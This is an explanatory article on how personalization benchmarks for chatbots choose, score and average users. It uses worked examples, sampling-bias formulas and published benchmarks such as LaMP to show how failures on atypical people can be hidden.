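# Do Personalization Benchmarks Built from Typical Users Hide Failures on Atypical People?

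## How a personalization benchmark chooses, scores and averages people

Personalization means adapting a system's output to one person, using that person's history, stated preferences or profile. Online shops and film sites do it when they recommend items. Chatbot developers now try to do it with large language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers, for example by giving a two-line reply to someone who doesn't want the full working. A personalization benchmark is a standard test of how well a system personalizes. It fixes a set of people, a set of tasks and a scoring rule so that researchers can compare systems.

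*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of personalization as finding, for each user separately, the way of responding that best satisfies that user's own preferences on average over the requests that come in. A benchmark result, however, is usually one number for everybody. Producing that number requires deciding whom to test, what counts as a right answer and how to combine the results. Any of these decisions can make a system look better for unusual people than it is.

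### Preference pairs and reward models

Much of the data in personalization benchmarks consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request and a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings that about 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Most people would probably have made the same choice, so this pair carries little information about personal taste, and less than a pair with one formal reply and one casual reply.

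Researchers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses so as to predict which one a person would prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores r1 and r2 into a probability:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability. An ordinary reward model takes only the request and the response as input, while a personalized one also takes information about the person, often a few of their earlier choices.

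To score such a model on one user, researchers split that user's pairs in two. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) gives the model one part as context and hides the other. The user's score is the fraction of hidden pairs on which the model picks the response that the user picked. This is a per-user score, meaning a system's quality measured on one person's held-out data, before any averaging over people. Random guessing earns about 50%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response gets the strictly higher score, so a tie counts as an error.

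### Ten users and four choices

Suppose ten people, A to J, use the same chatbot. Nine have each already made twenty choices, ten between a longer and a shorter answer and ten between a bulleted list and prose. E joined last week and has made only one. All ten then judge the same four new pairs, each containing a list and a prose answer. The benchmark tests a deliberately crude system that ignores who is choosing and always predicts that they will choose the list.

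| User | Longer answer chosen (of 10) | List chosen (of 10) | New choices predicted correctly (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| E | too little data | too little data | 3 |
| F | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| G | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| I | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| J | 9 | 1 | 1 |

E preferred prose on the first new pair. J preferred prose on the first three.

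The population is everyone the system serves, and the available data cover those who left a record. In this example the two groups are the same, though in practice they seldom are. Benchmark makers then filter out people who have made too few choices to learn from and to score. If they require ten earlier choices, E drops out. Real filters can exclude a much larger share of people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) kept 115 of the 13,383 people in a public set of chatbot votes because it required at least 25 votes from each.

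Suppose the makers can test only two people and pick them by k-means clustering. K-means sorts people into k groups, with k fixed in advance. Each person is represented by a point, whose coordinates here are the values in the two middle columns of the table. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centers, but the final grouping can depend on where the centers started.

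With k set to 2, A to D form one group and F to J the other, with centers at (1.75, 8) and (8.2, 6.4). Each center is an average, so it may not match any real person. For example, nobody can choose the longer answer 8.2 times out of ten. A benchmark that needs real choices can use the real user nearest to each center, here C and F. The related k-medoids method uses only real members as centers. F is 0.6 from the second center, while J is the farthest from it at 5.5 and G is the next farthest at only 2.0.

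The system predicts all eight of C's and F's new choices, so the benchmark result is 100%.

Who counts as central depends on what the coordinates measure. Gârbacea and colleagues clustered their voters into three groups using 768 numbers that describe each person's writing style. Someone at the center of one of these groups writes like the others in it but may not like the same answers.

### Three ways for a failure to disappear

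J's score is 25%, worse than tossing a coin, but nobody learns this from the benchmark as built because J was never selected. Careful reporting on C and F would not reveal J's result, and collecting more choices from them would only make the estimate more precise for the same two people. A filter that looks like ordinary quality control also removed E. Survey statisticians have a formula for the error that such selection introduces, which depends on how strongly a person's chance of selection correlates with that person's score.

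Now suppose the makers test all ten people. The system gets 36 of 40 choices right, or 90%. J is in the data this time, but the average hides J's result, because ten people served almost equally well could also produce 90%. Li (2023) describes the same arithmetic in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*. When a system recommends films, music or products, its average score can be good even if a minority's scores are bad, as long as the majority's are excellent.

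Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, simulated 100 users and tested several methods, including Group Preference Optimization, which learns a representation of each user from past choices. Its accuracy was 80.6% overall, but 34.0% for the 15 users whose preferences the others shared least and 88.8% for the remaining 85. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made this population lopsided, so the result does not estimate the size of the gap among real users. Anyone with the per-user scores can reveal this kind of failure by reporting them differently, but only if the benchmark included the people affected.

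Last, the benchmark may test J but score the answers by a standard that is not J's. If a majority vote of the ten users decides which response is right, the list wins all four pairs, by 8 to 2, 9 to 1, 9 to 1 and 10 to 0. The system is then scored as right every time, for J as for everyone else. Even a full table of per-user scores would show nothing wrong, which makes this failure the hardest to notice afterwards.

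A majority vote and a reward model trained on everyone's choices together are both forms of average rater, a single standard of judgment that stands in for many people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers the casual version. A shared model scores the two replies about the same, which satisfies neither user. General-purpose language models often serve as judges too. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four such judges had the same background material as the real users of a research tool, but predicted those users' satisfaction no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer, as the crude system above does.

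Benchmarks that use simulated users, whose preferences come from a model or a formula, can leave out atypical people from the start. In *PersonalLLM* (2024), each simulated user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, so a person like J can appear only if some mix of the ten produces J's choices. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues more generally that invented personas, simulated users and model judges may lead benchmarks to overestimate what systems can do.

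### What "atypical" can mean

J is clearly the atypical person in the table. In real data, who counts as atypical depends on the measure, and the literature uses several that give different results.

Distance from the center is the most literal measure of atypicality, but the center has to be specified. The average of all nine clustered users is at about (5.3, 7.1), which describes a person who takes the longer answer roughly half the time, and no one in the table does that. User A is fairly unusual when measured from that overall average, at a distance of 4.4, but thoroughly ordinary when measured from the center of A's own cluster, which is only 0.75 away.

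Distance also differs from how many people share a user's preferences, which Zhao and colleagues measure with the support rate. For each of a user's preference pairs, they calculate the share of other users who would choose the same response, then average those shares. One of the nine other users agrees with J on the first new pair, none on the second or third, and all nine on the fourth, so J's support rate is 10/36, or 28%. E's is 72%, and everyone else's is 89%. The new pairs never test length, so A and F have the same support rate even though their preferences about length are opposite.

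Being demographically rare is different from having rare preferences. Suppose A is the only one of the ten over seventy. A still agrees with the others as often as anyone does. A benchmark maker who recruited more people like A would cover ages better but would be no more likely to find J. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about real populations, that the rarity of a person's preferences need not follow any demographic label.

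Psychologists may instead mean an extreme score on a trait. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users would. They reported the errors separately for the lowest quarter of people on each trait, the middle half and the highest quarter. Half of all people therefore count as extreme on any trait, and some of them may score near the middle of the scale. The median Openness score in their data was 4.25 out of 5, so someone who scored 3, the midpoint, would very probably be in the lowest quarter.

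Finally, a person can be unusual only in having left little data, as E has. In one test on chatbot votes, Ryan and colleagues found that their method's accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional choice a user supplied. A system that learns from history may well serve E better in a month. J already has plenty of history, and more will help only if the system can make use of a rare taste. Li notes that either deviant taste or thin data can cause poor recommendations.

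Li also compared four published measures of how mainstream a user is, using a well-known set of film ratings. The measures were the user's average similarity to all other users, the density of close neighbors, the popularity of the films the user rated, and the output of a neural network that detects outliers. They correlated somewhat but differed greatly, and the same user could be mainstream by one measure and not by another. Li instead used the quality of a user's recommendations as the measure. This is a sensible way to decide whom a system should work harder for, but it cannot show whether atypical people are badly served, because it defines them as the people who are.

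### What would count as an answer

A benchmark built from typical users hides failures if a system does worse on atypical people and the benchmark's result doesn't show it. To test for both, researchers would need a broad group of real people, held-out choices from each person to score the system against, and a measure of atypicality fixed before anyone sees the scores. They would score one system on everyone, then recompute the result the way a benchmark maker would, from the users nearest the cluster centers, the most active users, majority profiles or an average rater. If scores fall as people become less typical and the recomputed result doesn't show the drop, the benchmark hides failures for that system and that measure of atypicality.

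A benchmark built from typical users does not hide failures on atypical people if scores stay level from the most typical people to the least, or if the selected users produce about the same average and share of very low scores as a random sample of equal size. A study that tested only typical users cannot show whether either condition holds.

A system can score high with generic guesses. The crude system above got 90% without using any information about anyone. Di Cursi and colleagues found that on real questionnaires, models given no text by the person sometimes did as well as models that had it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) checks for this by predicting a user's choices twice, once with that user's own learned preferences and once with another user's, and reporting the difference. For the crude system, the difference is zero for all ten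 people, including C and F.

Low scores also need checking, because someone who chooses almost at random will look badly served by every system. If people with unusual tastes also answer less consistently, part of the gap between their scores and other people's would be noise. Showing each person some of the same pairs twice would help show how predictable their choices are.

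## What statistical theory predicts about testing only typical users

The crude system scored 100% when tested only on users C and F, but it averaged 90% over all ten users. The survey statisticians' formula explains this ten-point error. It also shows when testing only typical users causes no error and when it underestimates the average.

### The error in a benchmark's average

Write q(u) for the system's per-user score on user u, and p(u) for that user's inclusion probability, the chance that u enters the test. E[ ] stands for an average over the whole population. If every selected person counts equally, the benchmark's expected result is the expected total score divided by the expected number of people tested:

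benchmark mean ≈ E[p·q] / E[p]

The covariance of p and q is E[p·q] − E[p]·E[q]. It is positive when people with a high p also tend to have a high q. Substituting it gives

benchmark mean − population mean ≈ Cov(p, q) / E[p]

which is exact if the design fixes the number of people tested. In the example, p is 1 for C and F and 0 for everyone else, so E[p] is 0.2. E[p·q] is also 0.2, because C and F both score 1. The covariance is therefore 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.02, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.10, the missing ten points.

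So an unrepresentative choice of users inflates the result only if the system works better for the people more likely to be tested. If the crude system had predicted everyone equally badly, testing on C and F would have given the right answer.

Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes* (2018) expresses the error in a sample's average as the product of three factors, which are the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, the square root of (N − n)/n for a sample of n people from a population of N, and the standard deviation of the outcome. The second factor is large when the sample is a small fraction of the population, so even a small correlation can cause a large error. Gârbacea and colleagues kept 115 of 13,383 chatbot voters, which makes this factor 10.7 if the 13,383 are treated as the population. If per-user scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation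 of only 0.05 would then move the average by almost 11 points.

Such a correlation can arise even when no one selects the users. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) discusses surveys that people choose to join. These surveys reach a large group cheaply and quickly but have methodological problems. Public chatbot votes also come from volunteers.

A larger sample reduces a different kind of error. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) bounded how far a reward model's average loss on a sample can be from its average in the population, assuming that researchers draw people at random. The bound depends on how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same person and how much the average loss differs between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first part. For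 a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person.

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% and varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. A thousand comparisons from ten people estimate the average with a standard error of about 4.9 points, while one comparison from each of a thousand people reduces it to 1.3. But a single comparison gives almost no information about how well the model works for that person, so the second design is useless for finding a J. Neither design helps if selection favors people for whom the model works well.

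Meng's later *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (2022) points out that a covariance is zero whenever either of its two variables is constant. Here the variables are a person's chance of selection and how well the system works for that person. A benchmark maker can give everyone the same chance of selection, or get the same effect by weighting the scores to offset unequal chances, but can't make the system work equally well for everyone.

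The formula applies to any quantity that has one value per user. If q(u) is 1 when the system scores below 50% on u and 0 otherwise, the benchmark's failure rate is zero, while the true rate is one in ten. If q(u) is the difference between two systems' scores, the formula gives the error in that difference. A benchmark of typical users can then rank the worse system first if the better system's advantage is mainly on other people.

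### One preference and a noisy history

A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose users differ only in how long they like answers to be. Each user's ideal length is the mean of the user's cluster plus a personal deviation d. The system knows the cluster mean and estimates d from the user's past choices, but the raw estimate contains random noise with variance t. The system therefore multiplies the estimate by a factor k between 0 and 1, a step statisticians call shrinkage. If k = 0, the system ignores the user's history and treats everyone in the cluster alike, and if k = 1, it uses the raw estimate unchanged.

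The system's error is (1 − k)d minus k times the noise. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

expected loss = (1 − k)²d² + k²t

The first term is the error from ignoring part of a real deviation, and only this term depends on the user. The second is the error from fitting noise.

If the deviations have variance 1 and t is 0.25, the population's average loss is (1 − k)² + 0.25k², which is lowest at k = 1/(1 + t) = 0.8.

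| User's deviation d | Loss without personalization (k = 0) | Loss at the best average setting (k = 0.8) | Loss without shrinkage (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact center) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Population average | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Personalization cuts the average loss by four fifths, but it raises the loss from 0 to 0.16 for a user at the exact center, because the system has no deviation to learn and follows noise instead. A benchmark of such users would rank the worst of the three systems first, which would be correct for the people tested. Experiments with simulated users have also produced this reversal. If deviations follow a bell curve, about 32% of users are close enough to the center (within 0.41) to be better off without personalization, and the ranking would be wrong for the other 68%.

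The system in the bottom row has the best average, but its loss at d = 3 is 0.52, more than three times its loss at the center. Users at d = 3 still gain more from personalization than users closer to the center, since their loss would otherwise be 9. They look poorly served if the benchmark reports final quality and well served if it reports improvement. The roughly 13% of users beyond d = 1.5 would do better with no shrinkage, so choosing the system with the best average leaves them worse off than they could be, even when the test includes everyone.

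Real benchmarks seldom test only the exact center. If developers instead tune k on the half of users nearest the center, the best k for that half is about 0.36, and the loss they report is 0.09. Across the whole population the loss is 0.44, which is almost five times the reported loss and more than twice the lowest achievable loss. At d = 3 the loss is 3.7.

The trade-off between the average and the extremes also appears in real data. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) predicted 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at bats. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be hard for the method. Shrinking every record strongly toward the group average, with a k of about 0.21, cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved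 the predictions for 15 players. It did not improve the prediction for Clemente, who started at .400, had a shrunken prediction of .290, and hit .346 for the rest of the season.

Efron and Morris then limited how far shrinkage could move a prediction from the player's own record. In theory, this lowers the largest expected loss for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where predicting without shrinkage gives 1, and keeps 80% of shrinkage's reduction in total expected loss. Clemente's prediction became .351. But the limit worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, because stronger shrinkage would have corrected more of his misleading early record. An unusual taste is hard to distinguish from a few odd choices in a short history, so a system can't simply treat every extreme record as reliable.

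### What one user per cluster leaves out

The model measures d from the cluster mean and assumes the system already knows that mean. This matters for benchmarks that take one central user from each cluster, because those users represent only the variation between cluster centers. Total variation among people is the variation between centers plus the variation of members around their own centers.

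For the nine clustered users in the earlier table, the squared distances from the overall average add up to 140.9. The gap between the two centers accounts for 98.1 of this, or 70%, and J alone accounts for 29.8 of the remaining 42.8. A test on central users mostly checks whether a system can put a person in the right group. On such a test, a system that only sorts people into types could match or beat one that adapts to each person.

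Taking one user per cluster can also underestimate average performance. If the benchmark makers had set k-means to find three clusters, the best split would have put J in a cluster of one, which would have guaranteed J a place in the test. The result would have been the average of 100%, 100% and 25%, which is 75%, compared with a population average of 90%. Adding one cluster turns an overestimate of 10 points into an underestimate of 15, because a cluster with one member counts as much as a cluster with four.

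Choosing test users by cluster is better for finding failures than drawing a small random sample, which could easily miss a small group. A small group with its own cluster is certain to be included, but it has to be distinct enough, on the coordinates the makers chose, to get one. Central members may also push the average up while small clusters push it down. These effects can cancel out, so an average that happens to be about right would be little evidence about either.

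### When atypical users are easier

In the model, a system that doesn't shrink at all has a loss of 0.25 on every user, regardless of their distance from the center, so testing only central users would measure its loss correctly.

How a benchmark scores answers also affects whether testing only typical users makes a system look better or worse than it is. Squared error grows with distance unless k is 1, but many benchmarks instead count correct predictions of a person's choices. Suppose a user's preference is the score gap between a longer and a shorter answer in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the cluster's mean is 0. The user at the center is indifferent and picks at random, so no system's expected accuracy can exceed 50%. A user at d = 3 picks the longer answer 95% of the time, and a system with k = 0.8 will correctly predict about 95% of that user's choices. The atypical person is much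 easier to predict in this case, so a benchmark of central users would make the system look worse than it is.

Now suppose the cluster mean is 2, so most members clearly prefer longer answers. The same system predicts 88% of the central user's choices and 99% for a user at d = 3, who has the same preference but more strongly. A user at d = −3 is just as far from the center but prefers shorter answers. Shrinkage pulls the estimate for this user toward the majority, sometimes past zero, and accuracy falls to about 66%. Distance alone therefore doesn't predict who will have low scores. J's problem in the earlier example arose because J's preference ran against the group's.

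### Almost nobody is average in ten ways

So far, users have differed in only one respect. Real preferences involve length, tone, format, detail and much else, and when people can differ in so many ways, even the most typical person may be quite far from the center. The best-known demonstration is *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), which was meant to help designers of military equipment. Daniels looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, using ten body measurements relevant to clothing.

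Daniels counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with the limits widened slightly to suit data recorded in whole centimeters. He aimed to include roughly the middle 25 to 30% of the men on each measurement. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of these, 302 also had an average chest circumference, and 143 of those had an average sleeve length. The next six measurements left 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2 men, and neither of those two was average on the tenth.

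If the measurements were independent and each range held exactly 30% of the men, the share who were average on all ten would be 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. That gives an expected 0.02 men among 4,063. The actual ranges held between 24% (waist) and 42% (neck) of the men, and multiplying all ten shares gives an expected 0.01 men, so finding no one who was average on all ten is unsurprising. However, the multiplication overstates how quickly men are eliminated. It predicts 0.05 men left after nine measurements, but two remained, because body measurements are somewhat correlated.

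The number of people who are average on all ten measurements isn't always zero. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with a slightly wider range of 0.35 standard deviations and found three such people among 6,068 US military personnel and none among 2,391 civilians. Preferences for chatbot answers may be more or less correlated than sleeve length and height, so these counts don't apply directly to chatbot users.

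Daniels also examined one of his last two men on 100 measurements. The man was in the middle 40% of the population on only 62 of them, below that range on 29 and above it on 9. The real user nearest to a cluster center is similarly close to average overall but still unusual in many particular ways.

This weakens the model's most pessimistic prediction. Suppose that preferences vary independently in ten dimensions, each with variance 1. A typical person is then about 3.1 from the center. If 115 users are sorted into three equal groups of about 38, the member nearest the center of a group is typically still 1.7 away from it. With the same noise as before, that person's average loss per dimension is 0.30 without personalization and 0.17 with k = 0.8, so testing on that person would now correctly favor the personalized system.

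A larger pool of people makes the problem worse again. Among 4,063 people, the nearest is about 1.0 from the center, and for that person not personalizing beats personalizing by 0.10 to 0.16. An invented persona that is average in every respect is at distance zero, however many dimensions there are. The model therefore predicts the greatest distortion for made-up average users and for the most typical real users in very large pools.

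Adding clusters is a slow way to cover ten dimensions. Halving the typical distance between people and their nearest cluster center takes about twice as many clusters in one dimension, but about 1,000 times as many in ten.

### What the user-diversity theorem covers

With many dimensions, it also matters how many different kinds of people a system learns from. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves a result about this for a setting where each response has hidden features that are the same for everyone, and each user has personal weights. A user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The system starts out knowing neither the features nor the weights. Users arrive at random and choose between responses, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two responses. Regret is the reward a user loses when the response the system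 ranks first isn't the user's real favorite.

Kang shows that a simple learning method keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, no matter how long it runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction in the feature space in which a mistake could change somebody's best response. Without this diversity, the worst-case regret of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a system that learns from a fixed set of past choices, the same diversity means that the number of choices needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable regret.

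The proof assumes a finite set of users and a family of models that includes the true one. Each user's best response must beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, which rules out people who are nearly indifferent between their two favorites. The growing lower limit applies to methods that keep sampling each response at a rate within a constant factor of a fixed starting model's rate. Kang also simulated ten users and ten features for 400,000 rounds, once in each of three settings. Nearly all the regret came early, but the last mistake was at round 102,781 in one run and round 379,720 in another.

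The theorem concerns the people a system learns from, not whom to test, and it measures success by averaging over them according to how often they arrive. For a user who makes up 1% of arrivals, the limit it implies can be 100 times looser than the limit on the average. Diversity in Kang's sense also differs from including atypical people. Ten users with moderate tastes can cover ten directions, while a hundred extreme users who all exaggerate one taste cover only one.

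Part of the algebra also applies to testing. If none of the test users gives any weight to formality, a system that has learned formality correctly will score the same as one that has learned it wrongly. Three test users can cover at most three directions, so if ten features matter, at least seven directions would go untested, whether those users are typical (cluster centers) or atypical.

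## How published benchmarks select their test users

The error formula uses each person's chance of entering the test and their score. Papers usually document the first, so readers can work out who is missing. But the scores of people the researchers didn't test are unknown, so readers can't tell how badly a system serves them.

### Testing the people with the most data

LaMP (short for Language Model Personalization) is a public benchmark with seven tasks, including predicting how many stars a person gave a product and writing the title that a scholar gave a paper. *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes how LaMP turns a person's record into a test. One of the person's reviews becomes the question, and the others become the history that the model can use. LaMP's users are therefore people who left a record of reviews, papers, news articles, film tags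 or tweets, which excludes anyone who reads a lot but writes nothing.

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested their method on the 100 LaMP users with the longest histories and trained a shared base model on everyone else's data. The method gives each person an adapter, a small set of extra model weights trained on that person's history. They chose the most active users because, they argued, people who want to own a personalized model must contribute a lot of data.

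Two years later, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, followed the same protocol on six LaMP tasks. They also picked the users with the longest histories from *LongLaMP* (2024), a related benchmark for longer texts. Their figures show how small a part of the available population the rule selects:

| Task | Users available | Users tested | Past items per tested user | Test questions per tested user |
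|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP movie tagging | 929 | 100 | 56 | 33 |
| LaMP news categories | 323 | 49 | 220 | 123 |
| LaMP product rating | 20,000 | 101 | 960 | 1.1 |
| LaMP news headlines | 1,643 | 100 | 270 | 67 |
| LaMP paper titles | 14,682 | 101 | 443 | 1.1 |
| LaMP tweet paraphrasing | 13,437 | 100 | 121 | 1.1 |
| LongLaMP abstracts | 22,721 | 101 | 1,291 | 1.4 |
| LongLaMP product reviews | 16,097 | 100 | 561 | 1.3 |
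| LongLaMP topic writing | 16,236 | 100 | 261 | 1.3 |

On product rating, the rule picks about one user in 200. These users are among the least typical in the data by activity, so this is not a benchmark of typical users in the ordinary sense. It leaves out average reviewers as well as occasional ones. User E from the earlier example, who has made only one choice, would be excluded, but J could be in the test if J wrote enough. The rule doesn't measure whether heavy reviewers have more common tastes than other people.

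The last column of the table shows a separate problem, which is that on six of the nine tasks, people with hundreds of past items get only one or two test questions each. That is too few to find a J even if one is in the test. The long histories give the method more to learn from but don't make each person's score more precise.

Sui and colleagues also tested their method with shorter histories for the same people, keeping the questions the same, and it kept its lead. This shows how the method performs with little data about a heavy reviewer. People who have only ever written ten reviews are still not in the test, and they may differ from heavy reviewers in other ways too. Tan and colleagues report that their method also does well for users at different activity levels, which is more relevant to light users.

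Other researchers use LaMP without this rule. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on the official validation sets, and *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) trains on 100 users and tests on 50 others. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) requires its LaMP and LongLaMP users to have at least 20 past items. It uses the first ten as history and a capped number of the rest as test questions. A minimum doesn't exclude people simply because others wrote more, but it still excludes E. A high minimum can exclude almost everybody, as when a 25-vote minimum left Gârbacea and colleagues with 115 people.

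*ALPBench* (Ren, She and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the features of a person's next purchase, using shopping records from the Chinese platform Kuaishou for 100 users in each of eight product categories. The researchers kept only people with at least one confirmed purchase in their history, to remove "inactive or low-intent users" with sparse records. They took the correct answers from purchases after a cut-off at a shopping festival, when, they argued, people buy more deliberately. These rules also exclude people who compare products for months and never buy, even though their records may be very long.

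### An outlier and nine generous reviewers

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied how to move a personal adapter to a new base model when a phone's software changes. Several LaMP entries could belong to the same person, so before choosing test users for movie tagging, they merged entries that shared more than half their history, which left only 50 users. Tan and colleagues had treated every entry as a separate user. They used a different version of the data, but if its entries overlap in the same way, their 100 movie-tagging users can't be 100 different people. LongLaMP may have the opposite problem, because its users average 1,291 past abstracts, so many that some "users" may be several researchers with the same name.

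Chen and colleagues kept the 20 people with the most films, then excluded the one with the most as an outlier. This person had tagged 3,190 films, 37% of them with the same tag, and accounted for 56% of all test items. The other 19 had between 92 and 251 films each.

An appendix gives the excluded person's results. Before the software change, the three personalized models were right on 48% to 51% of this person's films, about 6 to 8 points below the average for the other 19 people. The main question was how much accuracy changes when the adapter moves to a new base model. Including this person alters the average change by at most 0.1 points, so the exclusion didn't affect the conclusion.

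Chen and colleagues count each person equally when they average accuracy, so adding a twentieth person would lower the average by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. If they counted each film equally, the drop would be roughly 3 to 4 points.

The product rating test used the 100 people with the most reviews but skipped nine who gave the same score more than 90% of the time. These nine are unusual but very easy to predict, because always guessing five stars would be right at least 92% of the time for each of them. The personalized models were right about 75% of the time on the first 20 people who stayed in the test, so removing the nine makes the result look worse. The rule is still sensible because a high score on such people would be poor evidence of personalization.

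### Building test users from cluster centers

David, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ProfiLLM*, built their test users from cluster centers. Their system estimates how much a person knows about computers from how they ask a support chatbot for help. To get realistic profiles, they had 63 people fill in a questionnaire that scored each person from 1 to 5 on 23 topics, such as encryption and file management. They then ran k-means with k = 3, which produced an advanced, an intermediate and a novice center.

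To make a synthetic user, David and colleagues picked one of the centers at random, added noise to each of its 23 scores and had a language model turn the numbers into a written persona. They made 352 of these, and each asked the chatbot about five computer problems. Another language model then rated the conversations on how natural they were and how well they matched the profile. The researchers removed the synthetic users that scored below 8.5, which left 263.

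The three centers differ mainly in overall level, so this procedure tends to leave out people with uneven knowledge. For example, a network engineer who knows little else about computers would score high on all five networking topics and low on most others. The noise acts on each topic independently, so the chance that all five networking scores get noise from the top quarter of its range is 1 in 1,024, and the researchers could expect fewer than one such person among 352. The quality filter could make such people even rarer if the rating model marks odd combinations of skills as unnatural. The design is suitable for checking whether the system can tell novices from experts, but it would probably not reveal a failure on the network engineer.

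None of the LaMP, LongLaMP and ALPBench protocols above selects people for being near a center. One clear case of this practice is too little evidence to estimate how common it is or to treat it as the norm.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) also used k-means before choosing test users, but it drew people at random from every cluster in proportion to its size. Everyone therefore had roughly the same inclusion probability, which makes the covariance in the error formula close to zero. This sampling gave 200 test users for LaMP's citation task. The paper also used a second test set of 200 people who were as different as possible from the training population. Comparing a system's scores on the two sets gives fairly direct evidence about atypical people, at least by the measure of similarity used for clustering.

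*CoGenesis* (2024) selected pieces of writing rather than people. To get strongly personalized test material, it kept only the LaMP emails and paper abstracts that best matched the rest of the writer's profile. This filter is more likely to remove each person's least characteristic writing, and people whose writing varies a lot lose the most material.

This kind of selection can raise per-user scores. Tan and colleagues tested a system that looks up a relevant item in a person's history before writing a paper title. The overlap between its titles and the real ones was 0.505 with the full history, and 0.476 for a system that used no history. When they left only the 100 least relevant items in each history, the overlap fell to 0.475, so the history no longer helped.

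### Who is missing from a generated population

Benchmark makers can also take test users from a bank of invented people. For *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated 743,010 invented people, each with a background and a way of typing. They made the bank to produce training conversations, not as a benchmark, but any test users drawn from it will reflect its biases.

Doan and colleagues report that their invented people are younger, more educated and more comfortable with digital tools than a representative population, and that too many are students or work in technology. Only 7.9% of the profiles, almost 59,000, have low digital fluency. A benchmark maker who wanted such people could easily find them, but a random sample of 100 would include about eight.

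Unusual combinations of traits are harder to recover. Doan and colleagues matched digital fluency to occupation, and a repair step raised it wherever it looked implausibly low for a technical job. The same step rewrote job titles that didn't fit a person's age. Another model then rejected profiles it judged incoherent or unrealistic. These checks catch the generating models' mistakes, but real people can also have implausible profiles, and the checks make such people rarer in the bank. However, because early versions produced too many Swiss watchmakers, the researchers began choosing occupations independently of region, which creates combinations that a model would otherwise seldom produce.

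### Testing a prototype method near its own prototypes

Clusters can also be part of the method under test. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model that uses the preferences of similar users. The model first writes a description of each user's preferences. K-means sorts numerical versions of these descriptions into 50 clusters, and each cluster's center becomes a "user prototype". Further training adjusts the prototypes to predict choices better, with a penalty for moving far from the cluster's center. To score a response for someone, the system finds the nearest prototype, picks the most similar users in that group, and averages the scores based on their preferences with those based on the person's own.

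On chatbot votes, the system was 73.9% accurate when it scored each response 16 times using only the person's own preferences. Adding scores from eight similar users raised accuracy to 75.9%, but adding scores from 16 similar users lowered it to 72.6%.

If someone tested such a method only on the users nearest its prototypes, they would be testing it on the people the prototypes fit best, since a prototype usually describes people less well the farther they are from it. The test would be circular because the same distances would determine both how the method represents people and which people it is tested on. In the earlier model of answer length, a system that uses only the cluster mean would get a perfect score on such a test.

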